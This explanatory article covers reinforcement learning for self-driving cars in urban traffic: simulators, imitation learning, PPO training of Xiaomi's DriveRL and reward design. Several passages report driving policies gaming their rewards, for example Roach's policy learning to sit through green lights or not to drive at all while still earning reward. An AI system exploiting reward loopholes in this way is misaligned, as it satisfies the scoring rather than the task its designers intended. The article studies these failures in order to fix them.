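# Reinforcement learning for autonomous vehicles in urban traffic: rewards, multi-agent training and transfer to real roads

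## What reinforcement learning is asked to do in city driving

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number that grades the result, and adjusts itself to get higher numbers. In an autonomous vehicle, it can be used for the part that decides how far to turn the wheel, when to brake and when to pull out. Engineers have usually written that part by hand, as rules or as a formula that scores each possible path. Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards learning-based planning* that such a formula needs a lot of tuning before it produces anything like human driving. City streets make the job harder. Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017) point in *CARLA* to junctions with tens or hundreds of other road users in view, and to conflicts such as a pedestrian stepping out ahead while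 another car closes fast from behind.

### One left turn, in the vocabulary of the field

In a country that drives on the right, a car making an unprotected left turn has a green light but no arrow, so it must cross the path of oncoming traffic. Its computer has to choose an action perhaps ten times a second until the turn is over.

The *state* is the whole situation at one instant, including every road user's position and speed, the colour of the signal and, strictly, where each driver means to go. The *observation* is the part of the state that reaches the computer. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026), the computer receives the car's own motion, at most 31 neighbours within 50 metres, and up to 128 nearby pieces of road. In *Learning to Drive in a Day* (Kendall, Hawke and colleagues, 2018), it received one camera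 image and the car's speed and steering angle. The *action* is what the car does next. In the experiments of Dosovitskiy and colleagues, it was three numbers, for steering, throttle and brake.

The *policy* is the function, here a neural network, that turns an observation into an action. The *reward* is a number that the policy receives at each time step. Cornelisse and colleagues use about the simplest one possible: +1 for reaching the destination, −1 for a collision or for leaving the road, and 0 the rest of the time. Training tries to raise the *return*, which adds up the rewards to the end of the drive and counts later ones for less:

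J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ] = E[ Σₜ γᵗrₜ ]

Here π is the policy, rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is the *discount*, a number between 0 and 1. E is the average over all the ways the drive might go, since other drivers' behavior varies and the policy may choose partly at random.

The discount factor γ can determine whether a car learns to make a risky left turn. Suppose that turning at once gets the car to its destination in 5 seconds but has a 5% chance of causing a crash 3 seconds in, while waiting for the next gap takes 8 seconds and has no risk. With ten steps a second, the simple reward above and γ = 0.99, turning at once has a return of 0.54 and waiting has 0.45, so training favors the risky turn. With γ = 0.999, the returns are 0.86 and 0.92, so training favors waiting. The choice of reward matters at least as much. Kendall and colleagues rewarded forward speed and ended the drive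 at the first infraction, and they noted that a car trained this way might learn to avoid turns across traffic.

### Everyone else at the junction

During a left turn in real traffic, the next state depends on the actions of every road user, each of whom has a destination and sees only part of the scene. This is a partially observable stochastic game, and *Waymax* (Fu, Gulino and colleagues, 2023) builds its traffic simulator in that form. If the other cars moved by fixed laws, the turn would be a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the present state and the car's own action.

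Suppose the oncoming car slows down. Its driver may be yielding, about to turn right without signalling, or looking at a phone, and for a second or two the autonomous car observes the same thing in all three cases. It has to infer the driver's intention from motion and context, as Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) put it in their survey, *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*. The oncoming driver is also guessing what the autonomous car will do. If the autonomous car creeps forward, some drivers will ease off the accelerator and others will speed up to close the gap, so whether creeping is a good action depends on how people respond to it.

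Drivers' interests partly overlap. Each driver wants to get somewhere, and all of them gain from shared conventions about who goes first. That makes driving different from chess, where any strategy that beats the opponent will do. Cornelisse and colleagues warn that policies trained only among copies of themselves can settle on conventions that work well within the group but are incompatible with people. This matters because automated vehicles now operate in *mixed traffic*, meaning roads they share with human drivers, who took no part in the training.

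### Learning from recordings, and where it breaks

The obvious way to teach a policy human conventions is *imitation learning*. In its simplest form, it trains a network on many recorded moments of human driving to reproduce what the driver did at each one. It needs no reward function, and the policy learns the habits of ordinary drivers from the data.

The main weakness of imitation learning is that the policy's mistakes change what it observes next. Let ε be the chance that the policy departs from the human choice at a recorded moment, and T the number of steps in a drive. If mistakes did not affect later observations, the policy would make about Tε of them on average. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains why the total can instead reach the order of T²ε. At each step there is a chance ε of a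 first mistake, which may put the car in a situation that no recording covers. The policy can then be wrong at every remaining step, of which there may be nearly T. For a 30-second drive at ten steps a second, with ε equal to one in ten thousand, Tε is 0.03 and T²ε is 9.

That is a worst case, but *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) contains a proof that no method can avoid it without further assumptions about the task. It helps to assume that a good driver could recover from a mistake within a few steps. Ross and colleagues use this assumption to analyse their remedy, DAgger. The half-trained policy drives, an expert gives the right action for each place it reached, and these answers are added to the training data. Under the recovery assumption, mistakes with DAgger grow roughly in proportion to T.

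Straight roads mostly allow such recovery, but junctions are less forgiving. Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LaWanle*, tested six leading camera-based driving models on ordinary turns. Given single moments from recorded human drives, four of the models produced a successful plan for 86% to 95% of the turns. When the models had to drive through the turns in *closed loop*, where their own actions determined what they observed next, the six passed 36% on average, even under a looser rule. The recorded human drives passed 88% to 100%. The researchers could track how errors built up in one model. Its plans strayed more than a metre from the human path on 2–3% of frames when it was placed where the human had been, and on 12% when it continued from its own position. Rotating the car by 4 degrees at the entry to the junction made a model fail between a fifth and a third of the turns it otherwise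 passed. In nine of ten failed turns the car hit no other vehicle, so the models were mostly failing at the geometry of the road rather than at interacting with other drivers.

Human drivers seldom crash, so recordings of their driving contain few examples of the moments just before a crash and nothing to mark a crash as bad. This is a better argument for reinforcement learning than the usual one, compounding error. Reinforcement learning addresses compounding error by training in closed loop from the start, but DAgger also trains in closed loop and needs no reward. Gao and colleagues used DAgger to raise one model's pass rate on turns from 19% to 76% in the simulator where they trained the model.

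Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, tested this at Waymo, the American robotaxi company, using more than 100,000 miles of recorded city driving. They kept the imitation objective and added a simple penalty for coming too close to other vehicles or to the road edge. On the hardest scenes, collisions and departures from the road were more than 38% lower than with imitation alone. Reinforcement learning without the human data also did worse than the combination, with more swerving and more abrupt acceleration. The other cars in these tests repeated their recorded movements, so the result is better evidence about handling difficult scenes than about negotiating with people.

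### Why the practice happens in simulation

A policy that learns from scratch begins with nearly random actions, which in a city lead to crashes. In simulation, crashes hurt no one, and researchers can repeat a dangerous situation, such as a child in the road, as often as they like. Simulation can also supply the large amount of experience the method needs. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained their reinforcement learner for 10 million steps, about 12 days of non-stop driving, stopping there because realistic simulation took so much computation. On routes with other traffic, in the town where it had trained, the policy reached its destination 7% of the time, compared with 83% for a policy that imitated 14 hours of human driving. They suspected that reinforcement learning needed far more tuning than a slow simulator allowed. According to Cornelisse and colleagues, current simulators produce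 between 300,000 and 20 million steps a second on one consumer graphics card, so the same 10 million steps would now take about half a minute at most.

Most of that speed comes from not rendering images. An *object-level simulator* represents traffic as boxes with positions and speeds on a map of lanes and traffic signals. The policy usually receives the true position of each nearby car, which a real vehicle would have to estimate from its sensors. A *photorealistic simulator* also renders the camera images. Older ones use video-game engines, whose streets look noticeably unlike real ones. *HUGSIM* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2024) instead rebuilds streets from recorded drives. It fits a cloud of small, soft-edged coloured blobs to the camera footage, then renders the cloud from the simulated car's position. The images, particularly the lane markings, become harder to get right as the car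 leaves the recorded path. Photorealistic simulators can train or test the whole chain from camera to steering, but each step takes much more computation.

Either kind of simulator also needs a source of behaviour for the other cars, and the two most common sources need little computation. *Log replay* moves each car along its recorded path whatever the policy does. This reproduces human motion exactly, but the other cars don't react when the policy does something the recorded driver did not. If the simulated car turns left into a gap where the original driver waited, the oncoming car will drive into it without braking.

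The alternative is the *Intelligent Driver Model*, or IDM, a formula for following the car in front:

acceleration = A · [ 1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (g\*/g)² ], with g\* = g₀ + vτ + vΔv / (2√(AB))

The car's speed is v and its desired speed v₀; g is the gap to the vehicle ahead and Δv the speed at which that gap is closing. The constants are the maximum acceleration A, a comfortable braking rate B, a minimum gap g₀ and a time headway τ. On an empty road the last term vanishes and the car settles at v₀. As the gap shrinks towards g\*, the car brakes. IDM cars therefore react only to whatever is directly ahead. An IDM car will brake for a vehicle that has turned across its lane, but it will never slow down to let one turn or speed up to get there first. In the nuPlan benchmark of Karnchanachari and colleagues, only vehicles follow IDM; pedestrians and cyclists still replay their recorded movements, because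 their behaviour is hard to model.

The choice of simulated traffic affects what a policy learns. Fu and colleagues trained one reinforcement learner among IDM cars and another among replayed cars. The IDM-trained policy collided in 6.5% of scenes among IDM cars and in 25% among replayed cars. Some of those collisions happen because replayed cars cannot brake, but the replay-trained policy collided in only 8.7% of scenes in the same test, so most of the difference must come from training. The researchers explain that IDM cars stop for the policy, which gives it little reason to learn to avoid them. *nuPlan-R* (2025) takes a newer approach, replacing nuPlan's IDM cars with learned traffic models.

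Five simulators and benchmarks are common in this field. CARLA, a city simulated in a game engine, tests whether a policy can use simulated sensors to drive to a destination among cars and pedestrians in changing weather. nuPlan, which draws on 1,282 hours of human driving in four cities, tests only planning and supplies the positions of other road users. Waymax tests planning on nine-second scenes from Waymo's recordings and runs fast enough for training too. *NAVSIM* (2024) tests a single four-second plan, based on real camera and lidar data, against traffic that does not respond to it. HUGSIM tests whether a policy can keep driving in closed loop on reconstructed camera images, sometimes with another car steering toward it.

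The high scores on single moments in the turning experiment came from NAVSIM, which evaluates four-second plans. Errors have little time to accumulate in four seconds, but they can build up over routes of several minutes. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) gives this "snowball effect" as a likely reason why good NAVSIM scores do not guarantee good driving over such routes.

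### From one car on a private road to billions of steps

In 2018 Kendall and colleagues trained a small electric car directly on the road. With a safety driver aboard and a speed limit of 10 km/h, it learned to follow a 250-metre private lane with no traffic in 11 attempts, about 15 minutes. The algorithm's settings had been chosen in a simulator. In 2019 Błażej Osiński and colleagues reported driving a real car with a policy trained in simulation, which became the more common approach. Much of the work then moved to the CARLA simulator, and *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) covers around 100 papers that used it. From 2023, fast object-level simulators such as Waymax allowed much larger training runs. By 2026 Cornelisse and colleagues could run 20 billion steps, some 63 years of driving, in 15 hours on one graphics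 card.

Developers now build a policy in a fairly settled order. They decide what the policy observes and controls and which algorithm trains it, then write the reward, check it for faults and add safety limits that apply regardless of the reward. They fill the streets with other drivers, often copies of the policy itself, and work on how the policy behaves among people. Some also reward it for improving the flow of traffic as a whole. They usually add camera input after that, then test the policy in simulation and finally in a real vehicle with a safety driver. At every stage, it is unclear how much of a gain made among cars that replay recorded driving, follow formulas or copy the policy will carry over to traffic with human drivers.

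## Setting up the training: observations, actions and the learning algorithm

*DriveZero* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail how DriveRL, a driving policy from the Chinese company Xiaomi, learned to drive in simulation in about 21 hours. DriveRL is a privileged policy, meaning that it receives the true positions of other road users, and its main job is to teach a camera-only policy, also called DriveZero. DriveRL's network has 5.7 million parameters, or adjustable numbers, which start at random values, with no imitation of human driving beforehand.

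### From recordings to interactive worlds

The run uses 922,703 scenes from the nuPlan recordings. Each scene contains a map, the state of the traffic lights and the movements of the road users over about 20 seconds. The simulator recreates the opening moment, and the policy then controls the car that made the recording, choosing an action five times a second. A formula called the *kinematic bicycle model* turns each action into a new position. It treats the car as if it had one front wheel and one rear wheel that never slide.

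Each of the 96 graphics cards runs 2,048 of these worlds at once, for a total of 196,608. In half of them the other vehicles replay their recorded paths, and in the other half they follow a version of IDM. Pedestrians and cyclists always replay their recordings. The mixture makes sense because, in the Waymax experiment, a policy trained only among IDM cars crashed often among replayed ones. Xiaomi's simulator also makes a few of the vehicles ahead brake suddenly to a stop, at up to 10 m/s², because recordings contain few such stops.

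Replay causes a problem once the policy drives differently from the human, because some road users enter a recording partway through. Suppose the human driver waited at a junction and, six seconds in, a van came out from behind a lorry and crossed the space ahead. If the policy has already pulled into that space, the simulator will create the van on top of it. The policy could not have foreseen this crash but would still be penalised for it, and many such penalties would teach it to stay wherever the human had been.

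DriveRL's simulator adds a late-arriving road user only if the policy's car is within 5 metres and 0.35 radians (20 degrees) of the recorded car's position and heading at that moment, and the new road user would not overlap anyone already there. At 36 km/h a car covers 5 metres in half a second, so a policy that runs slightly ahead of the recorded driver meets none of the late arrivals and trains on emptier streets than the real ones.

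### How PPO improves the policy

DriveRL learns with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO alternates between driving and adjusting the network. In the driving phase, every world runs for 110 steps, or 22 seconds. At each step, the policy outputs a probability distribution over actions and samples one from it, so that it also tries actions other than the most probable one. The simulator stores each observation, action and reward, and the probability the policy gave to the action. One round yields up to 21.6 million steps.

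PPO must then work out which actions were good. The rewards that followed an action are a poor guide by themselves, because they also depend on how promising the situation already was. PPO therefore trains a *value network*, also called a critic, to predict the return from each situation. The *advantage* of an action measures how much better things went than the value network had predicted:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

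Âₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

V(sₜ) is the predicted return at step t, and δₜ is the surprise in that one step. The constant λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later surprises count. A higher λ relies less on the value network's predictions, which may be wrong, and more on the rewards that actually followed, which vary a lot by chance. DriveRL uses γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, so a surprise 2.3 seconds after the action counts half as much as an immediate one.

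Suppose the car is waiting to turn left and the value network predicts a return of 0.50. The policy starts the turn, which it had given a probability of 0.20. The oncoming car turns out to be slowing, and the predicted return rises to 0.61. With no reward in that step, δ = 0.99 × 0.61 − 0.50, or about 0.10. If δ is zero in every later step, the advantage is also 0.10.

An obvious update would make actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. That works for one small adjustment. After many adjustments on the same data, the policy has changed so much that the data no longer describe how it drives. PPO guards against this with the ratio ρₜ, the new probability of the recorded action divided by the old one. It adjusts the network to raise

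L = E[ min( ρₜÂₜ , clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Âₜ ) ]

The clip function replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. DriveRL sets ε to 0.2, so the limits are 0.8 and 1.2. For the left turn, the objective changes as follows when the update makes turning more likely:

| New probability of turning | ρ | ρ × 0.10 | Clipped ρ × 0.10 | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
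| 0.23 | 1.15 | 0.115 | 0.115 | 0.115 |
| 0.24 | 1.20 | 0.120 | 0.120 | 0.120 |
| 0.26 | 1.30 | 0.130 | 0.120 | 0.120 |

Above 0.24 the objective stops rising, so this sample no longer pushes the probability up. If the advantage had been −0.10 and the update had still raised the probability to 0.26, the unclipped term would be −0.13 and the clipped term −0.12. The objective takes the minimum, −0.13, so the sample still pushes the probability back down. Clipping only stops a sample from pushing the probability further past the limit. Because the same network handles every situation, adjustments made for other samples can still carry this probability past it.

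Schulman and colleagues tested the clip on seven simulated robot-control tasks, scaling scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The average score was 0.82 with ε = 0.2 and −0.39 without clipping, because on one task the unclipped policy ended up far worse than random.

DriveRL goes through each round of driving data four times, making 44 adjustments, then discards the data and collects more. Over 2,400 rounds, it collects as many as 52 billion steps, or about 330 years of driving.

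The number of policy updates per training round matters a good deal. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) retrained Roach, an earlier PPO policy for the CARLA simulator that originally used 960 tiny updates per round. Switching to settings borrowed from Atari video games, with 16 updates per round and a step size 25 times larger, raised the driving score from 22 to 33 out of 100 and cut training from 32 hours to 22. The driving score is the share of the route completed, with a deduction for every infraction. When only the step size was raised and the 960 updates were kept, the score fell to 2.

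PPO's main drawback is that it discards so much experience. Other algorithms, such as deep Q-learning, keep old experience in a buffer and reuse it, which helps when the simulator is slow. With a fast simulator, new data is quick to generate and PPO's stability matters more. Delavari and colleagues class both types as *model-free* methods, which learn without building a model of how the world responds, and found that more than 80% of CARLA studies use such methods. Jaeger and colleagues raised their CARLA policy's score from 31 to 64 by training for 300 million steps instead of 10 million and using larger batches. The self-play system Gigaflow trained for a trillion steps, at more than a million a second.

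### What the policy observes

DriveRL's input consists of the car's own motion, up to 95 other road users within 200 metres, and up to 256 pieces of the map. It includes five snapshots of each road user, covering the last 0.8 seconds, and the end points, type, speed limit and signal colour of each piece of map. The network turns every item into a list of 256 numbers and combines the lists by *attention*, a weighted sum that gives the most weight to the items most relevant to the car's situation.

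Jaeger and colleagues represent the scene as a top-down image of 256 by 256 pixels, at two pixels per metre. An image can show any number of pedestrians, whereas a list has to drop some when it is full. Drawing an image at every step takes time, though, and on nuPlan it remained one of the main limits on training speed. They also found that a policy could do well on CARLA and nuPlan using other vehicles' current speeds, without their earlier positions. This may reflect the benchmarks more than real driving, since cars that replay a log or follow IDM give a policy little reason to infer intentions from recent motion.

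It is a bad idea to train a policy on information that the real car will lack. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, are preparing a policy for the streets of Tartu, Estonia. It receives the nearest 63 objects and 200 road segments, but no labels distinguishing pedestrians from cars, because the perception software on their vehicle does not provide them. The policy has to infer the difference from size and speed. The value network can receive extra information, since the finished policy can drive without that network. Jaeger and colleagues gave theirs the remaining length of the route and the time left before a timeout, though this made no clear difference to the score.

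### Telling the policy where to go

A policy also needs a destination, but one taken from recorded driving can reveal too much about what the human did. If the policy is given the driver's actual path, most of the steering problem is already solved. Jaeger and colleagues point out that this has happened with Waymo's open data. Because the data lack public route information, some researchers used the recorded path itself, and others used the lane the human had driven in. nuPlan supplies the route as blocks of road, which do not reveal the driver's lane.

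DriveRL's training goals come from the recording. The simulator picks one or two of the car's future positions, favouring later ones, and half the time moves them to the centre of a nearby lane. The policy receives these points but not the path between them, so it can choose how to reach them. In tests, the goals come from the planned route instead. The far point lies as far ahead as the car would travel in 12 seconds, and at least 60 metres ahead unless the route ends sooner. The near point lies halfway to it. Both move forward at every step.

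The near point matters more than the far one. When He and colleagues replaced it with a copy of the far point, the average nuPlan score fell from 93.0 to 91.5, while using the near point alone barely changed it. Sisask and colleagues generate up to eight waypoints from the map's lane network, without using recordings. The waypoints are about five seconds apart at the speed limit, and the policy observes the next two.

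Too much route guidance can also make a policy drive worse. In CARLA, Jaeger and colleagues found that a policy given a complete lane-by-lane route followed it even when the reward allowed other lanes. It changed lanes where the route planner had specified, sometimes into other cars. They then showed the route only inside junctions and extended the view from 30 to 78 metres ahead and from 8 to 50 metres behind. Vehicle collisions fell by about a third, but the policy took wrong turns, and the share of the route it completed fell from 94% to 63%. With 300 million steps of training, route completion recovered to 82%.

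### What the policy controls

Most planners tested on nuPlan output *waypoints*, a series of future positions, and a separate controller works out the steering and braking needed to follow them. People can inspect waypoints before the car acts on them, and the same planner can work for cars that handle differently. But the controller adds its own errors. When Jaeger and colleagues ran recorded human paths through two controllers on 1,118 nuPlan scenes, the paths scored 93.5 out of 100 with nuPlan's standard controller and 96.2 with a more accurate one.

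Policies trained with reinforcement learning often control the car directly. The Tartu policy chooses from seven accelerations, between −4 and 4 m/s², and thirteen steering angles. The simulator offered only sharp angles by default, and the cars could not keep straight until the researchers added gentler ones. A policy that controls the car directly must also learn how that particular car responds. The Tartu policies made no real progress in CARLA, whose cars respond differently, until the researchers randomly varied the strength of steering and acceleration during training.

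DriveRL controls *jerk* (the rate at which acceleration changes) and the rate at which the steering angle changes. Braking and steering therefore cannot jump from one decision to the next, which rules out the most uncomfortable driving but slows the car's reactions a little. With jerk limited to −8 m/s³, a car at steady speed needs half a second to reach a braking rate of 4 m/s².

PPO samples actions at random, so the shape of the distribution also matters. A normal distribution extends beyond the car's limits, so the simulator must cut off some commands. The *Beta distribution* covers only the range from 0 to 1, which DriveRL rescales to the permitted range. If its two shape parameters, α and β, are both below 1, the probability is concentrated at the ends, which means full throttle or full braking. DriveRL restricts both to values above 1, which gives the distribution a single peak. Jaeger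 and colleagues found that normal distributions did much worse than Beta distributions. Keeping α and β above 1 made no difference to their driving score, which does not measure comfort.

After training, the policy no longer samples its actions at random. DriveRL uses the peak of the beta distribution, while Jaeger and colleagues prefer the average. For α = 2 and β = 4, the peak is 0.25 and the average is 0.33, which correspond to jerks of −4.8 and −3.7 m/s³ in DriveRL's range. The average scored one point higher in CARLA, well within the variation between training runs.

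### How well DriveRL drives on nuPlan

nuPlan scores each 15-second scene from 0 to 100. The score is a weighted average of progress, time to collision, speed-limit compliance and comfort, which the benchmark cuts, often to zero, for failures such as an at-fault collision. He and colleagues used three common sets of scenes: Val14, a deliberately hard set and a random one. They ran each set with replayed vehicles and again with IDM vehicles. The table compares DriveRL with the recorded human path and with three earlier planners. PDM-Closed is a rule-based planner that simulates several paths and picks the best. Diffusion Planner imitates human driving. CaRL is the policy of Jaeger and colleagues, in a version whose reward they matched to nuPlan's score.

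| | Val14, replay | Val14, IDM | Hard, replay | Hard, IDM | Random, replay | Random, IDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human log | 93.5 | 80.3 | 86.0 | 68.8 | 94.0 | 75.9 |
| PDM-Closed | 92.8 | 92.1 | 65.1 | 75.2 | 90.1 | 91.6 |
| Diffusion Planner | 89.9 | 82.8 | 76.0 | 69.2 | 89.2 | 82.9 |
| CaRL | 93.9 | 93.1 | – | – | – | – |
| DriveRL | 95.2 | 94.3 | 90.0 | 89.2 | 94.5 | 95.0 |
| DriveRL with search | 95.5 | 94.5 | 91.1 | 89.2 | 95.9 | 95.1 |

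DriveRL scores higher than the human log in every column, but its three wins with IDM traffic mean little because the recorded path cannot respond to cars that no longer move as they did in the recording. In replayed traffic, DriveRL leads by 1.6, 4.0 and 0.5 points, and the more accurate controller would put the human log above DriveRL on Val14.

The comparison with other planners is sounder, and the gap is largest on the hard set. DriveRL leads CaRL on Val14 by only a little over a point and trained for about fifty times as many steps, so it is hard to credit the lead to any particular design choice. Training and testing also used the same two kinds of traffic, replayed cars and IDM cars. The policy does well with both, but the scores don't measure how it would do among human drivers.

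### Searching over actions while driving

Once training is over, the value network usually has no further use. He and colleagues put it to work in a *test-time search*, which spends extra computation on each decision and leaves the policy unchanged. At every step, the search takes the policy's preferred action and draws up to 63 alternatives from its distribution. It simulates one second ahead for each of them, with the policy's preferred actions after the first. It then adds up the rewards along the way and the value network's prediction for the situation at the end:

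S = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ⁴r₄ + γ⁵V(s₅)

A simulated crash or departure from the road ends the sum early. The car takes the best alternative only if its score beats the preferred action's by at least 0.03, roughly DriveRL's reward for three steps of faultless driving. The margin is there because both the simulation and the value network are approximate, so a small difference may be noise.

With 8 candidates the mean over the six tests rose from 93.01 to 93.12, and with 64 it reached 93.57. During the simulated second, every other road user keeps its current acceleration and turn rate, whatever the policy's car does. The search can therefore detect that an action would cause a collision with a car that keeps going, but not that edging forward would cause that car to yield.

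The results fit that assumption. With 64 candidates, the gain averaged 1.0 point in replayed traffic, where other cars ignore the policy, and 0.1 in IDM traffic, where they brake for it. Part of the difference may be that IDM cars prevent some collisions themselves, so the search has less to fix. Human drivers respond in more ways than IDM cars do, so the larger gain is less likely than the smaller one to carry over to real streets.

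## Writing the reward function

PPO trains a policy to increase whatever reward the designers write down, whether or not a high total means good driving. DriveRL's nuPlan scores and the gains from its search depend on a formula that people at Xiaomi chose by hand. Other groups have chosen very different formulas.

### What the reward has to cover

Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, sort the terms in published driving rewards into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. On city streets, the reward should encourage a car to advance along its route and discourage it from hitting anything, leaving the road, running red lights, taking someone else's right of way, straying from its lane or jolting its passengers.

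A simulator has to calculate each of these at every step, and even progress is hard to measure. A reward for speed also rewards driving fast in the wrong direction, and a reward for reducing the straight-line distance to the destination ignores the layout of the streets. Abouelazm and colleagues recommend measuring distance along the route. The Waymo experiment of Lu and colleagues had no progress term, only penalties for collisions and for leaving the road. Jaeger and colleagues point out that a car that never moved would get a perfect score under such a reward if the other cars braked for it. The Waymo policy learned to drive because it was also trained to imitate people, and because replayed cars run into anything that stops in their way.

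Right of way is harder still. Sisask and colleagues, who are preparing the policy for Tartu, have not found a general way to calculate whether a car gave way at a junction, so their reward has no term for it. Comfort depends on how passengers feel. For nuPlan, Jaeger and colleagues used the benchmark's own limits, which come from human driving and allow braking of about 4 m/s². CARLA has no comparable record of human driving, so they set a loose limit of 20 m/s², which is more than almost any road car can reach when braking.

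The reward terms conflict with each other. A parked car rarely causes a crash but makes no progress. A penalty for hard braking discourages the emergency stop that would prevent a collision, and passing a parked van means leaving the centre of the lane. *DriveZero* measures one such conflict. DriveRL's reward has no term for red lights, and in a separate, smaller training run the policy ran them at a rate of 3.88%, counting only scenes where the human driver had obeyed the signal. Adding a red-light term cut the rate to 2.03% but lowered all six nuPlan scores by 1.2 to 3.1 points. nuPlan does not penalise running red lights, so the lower rate did not directly improve those scores.

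### Weighted sums

The most common design multiplies each term by a weight and adds up the results:

r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

The Tartu reward has this form. Its main terms are below, where v is the car's speed in metres per second and C is the weight, which differs from driver to driver. The simulator takes ten steps a second.

| Event | Reward | Range of C |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint | +0.25 | fixed |
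| Hitting another vehicle | −C(1 + 0.1v) | 0 to 1 |
| Hitting the road edge | −C(1 + 0.1v) | 0 to 1 |
| Crossing a red light's stop line | −C | 0 to 1 |
| Accelerating, braking or cornering above 3 m/s² | −C per step | 0 to 0.01 |
| Driving against the lane direction | about −C per step | 0.000025 to 0.025 |
| Moving along the lane at 2.5 m/s or more | up to +0.00025 per step | fixed |

There is also a small term for staying near the centre of the lane.

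The weights set the size of each penalty relative to the reward for reaching waypoints. With the highest collision weight, the penalty for hitting a car at 10 m/s is 2, as much as a driver can get from all eight of its waypoints. With a weight of 0.1, the penalty for hitting one at 5 m/s is 0.15, so a driver that bumps another car to reach a waypoint gains more reward than it loses. Driving the wrong way cancels the reward for one waypoint every second at the highest weight and about every 17 minutes at the lowest.

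The factor 1 + 0.1v gives a car that can no longer avoid a crash a reason to brake, which a flat penalty would not. The effect is mild, since the penalty for a collision at 50 km/h is only about twice the penalty at 5 km/h. With another formula in the review by Abouelazm and colleagues, −x(v² + 0.5), where x sets the size of the penalty, the ratio would be about 80.

Abouelazm and colleagues found little guidance on choosing weights, and the right balance may differ between a quiet street and a motorway merge. One alternative is to rank the goals and consider them in order, as one system in their review does with correct lane changes, safety, traffic rules and comfort. Ranking removes the weights, but someone then has to tune a threshold for "good enough" for each goal.

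### Products

DriveRL multiplies most of its terms:

r = h + (1 − d) · ( g + (1/H) · q₁q₂q₃q₄q₅q₆ )

The hard penalty h is −1 for a collision. For leaving the road, it starts from −2 and depends on speed. Either event ends the drive and sets d to 1, which removes the rest of the formula for that step. The goal bonus g is 0.5, given once when the car first comes within 1.5 metres of its goal. H is the length of the drive, 110 steps. The six q terms are scores from 0 to 1 for crossing into other lanes, distance from the centre line, the kerb, comfort, time to collision and speeding. A full drive with perfect scores adds up to 1.

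The product makes it impossible to offset a bad score with good ones, as a comparison with the plain average shows:

| Six scores | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|
| All 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Five at 1, one at 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| All 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| Five at 1, one at 0 | 0 | 0.83 |

Under the average, a car could speed for the whole drive and keep 83% of the reward. Under the product, it would get nothing.

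The drawback of the product is that improving five of the scores changes nothing while the sixth is zero, and a low total does not show which score caused it. To address this, the Xiaomi team has the value network make eight predictions, one for the hard penalties, one for the goal bonus and one for each of the six scores. At each step, they divide the product among the six scores according to how far each fell short of 1. The eight parts still add up to the same reward, so the policy's objective does not change.

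None of the six scores directly rewards movement. A car sitting still in the middle of its lane should do well on all of them unless another vehicle hits it. The main incentive to move in DriveRL is the goal bonus, which is worth half as much as faultless behaviour over a whole drive.

### Route completion with deductions

CaRL, the policy of Jaeger and colleagues, also uses a product, but what it multiplies is progress:

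r = RC · p₁p₂p₃… − T

RC is the percentage of the route the car completed in that step. Each p is a factor between 0 and 1 that stays at 1 while the car drives properly. Driving on the pavement or in an oncoming lane sets its factor to 0. The speeding factor falls steadily to 0 at 8 km/h over the limit, and the lane position factor falls from 1 on the centre line to 0 on the lane marking. Without the lane position factor, the policy still learned to drive but ignored lanes. A predicted collision within one second halves the reward, and there are six comfort limits, each of which takes off a twelfth if the car breaks it.

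Six events end the drive: a collision, leaving the road, running a red light, failing to stop at a stop sign, straying more than 30 metres from the route, and standing still for more than 90 seconds. T is 1 for collisions and red lights and 0 otherwise.

Jaeger and colleagues designed this reward after studying the one used by Roach, the earlier CARLA policy. Roach's reward adds up terms for matching a target speed, position and heading, all of which come from hand-written rules. This gives the policy feedback at every step, but poor rules encourage poor driving. The reward also had a loophole, because a car standing at a red light got the full reward for speed at every step. CARLA's lights are red much longer than they are green, so the policy sometimes learned to sit through the green and wait for the next red. Many training runs eventually stopped doing this, but the cars still slowed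 down as they approached a green light. CaRL's reward closes the loophole because it is based on route completion, which can't exceed 100%.

They then trained with both rewards, varying the number of samples PPO averages for each network update. With 256 samples, Roach's reward gave a driving score of 34 and the simple reward 21. With 1,024 samples, Roach's reward gave 2 and the simple reward 38. The policy with Roach's reward had learned not to drive on many routes, which still earned the position and heading terms. Averaging over more samples makes each update less random, which Jaeger and colleagues suspect makes this behavior harder to escape. The result matters because larger batches let many simulators supply data in parallel, which made CaRL's later run of 300 million steps possible.

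This is evidence against Roach's reward more than against summed rewards in general. The self-play system Gigaflow also uses a weighted sum, and *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) reports training it with batches of 256,000. Jaeger and colleagues also did better on nuPlan with a partial sum, in which they added the four quantities in nuPlan's weighted average, using the benchmark's weights, instead of multiplying them. The Val14 score rose by 2.6 points in replayed traffic and 2.5 among IDM cars. They also doubled the amount of training, so the gain cannot all be attributed to the reward.

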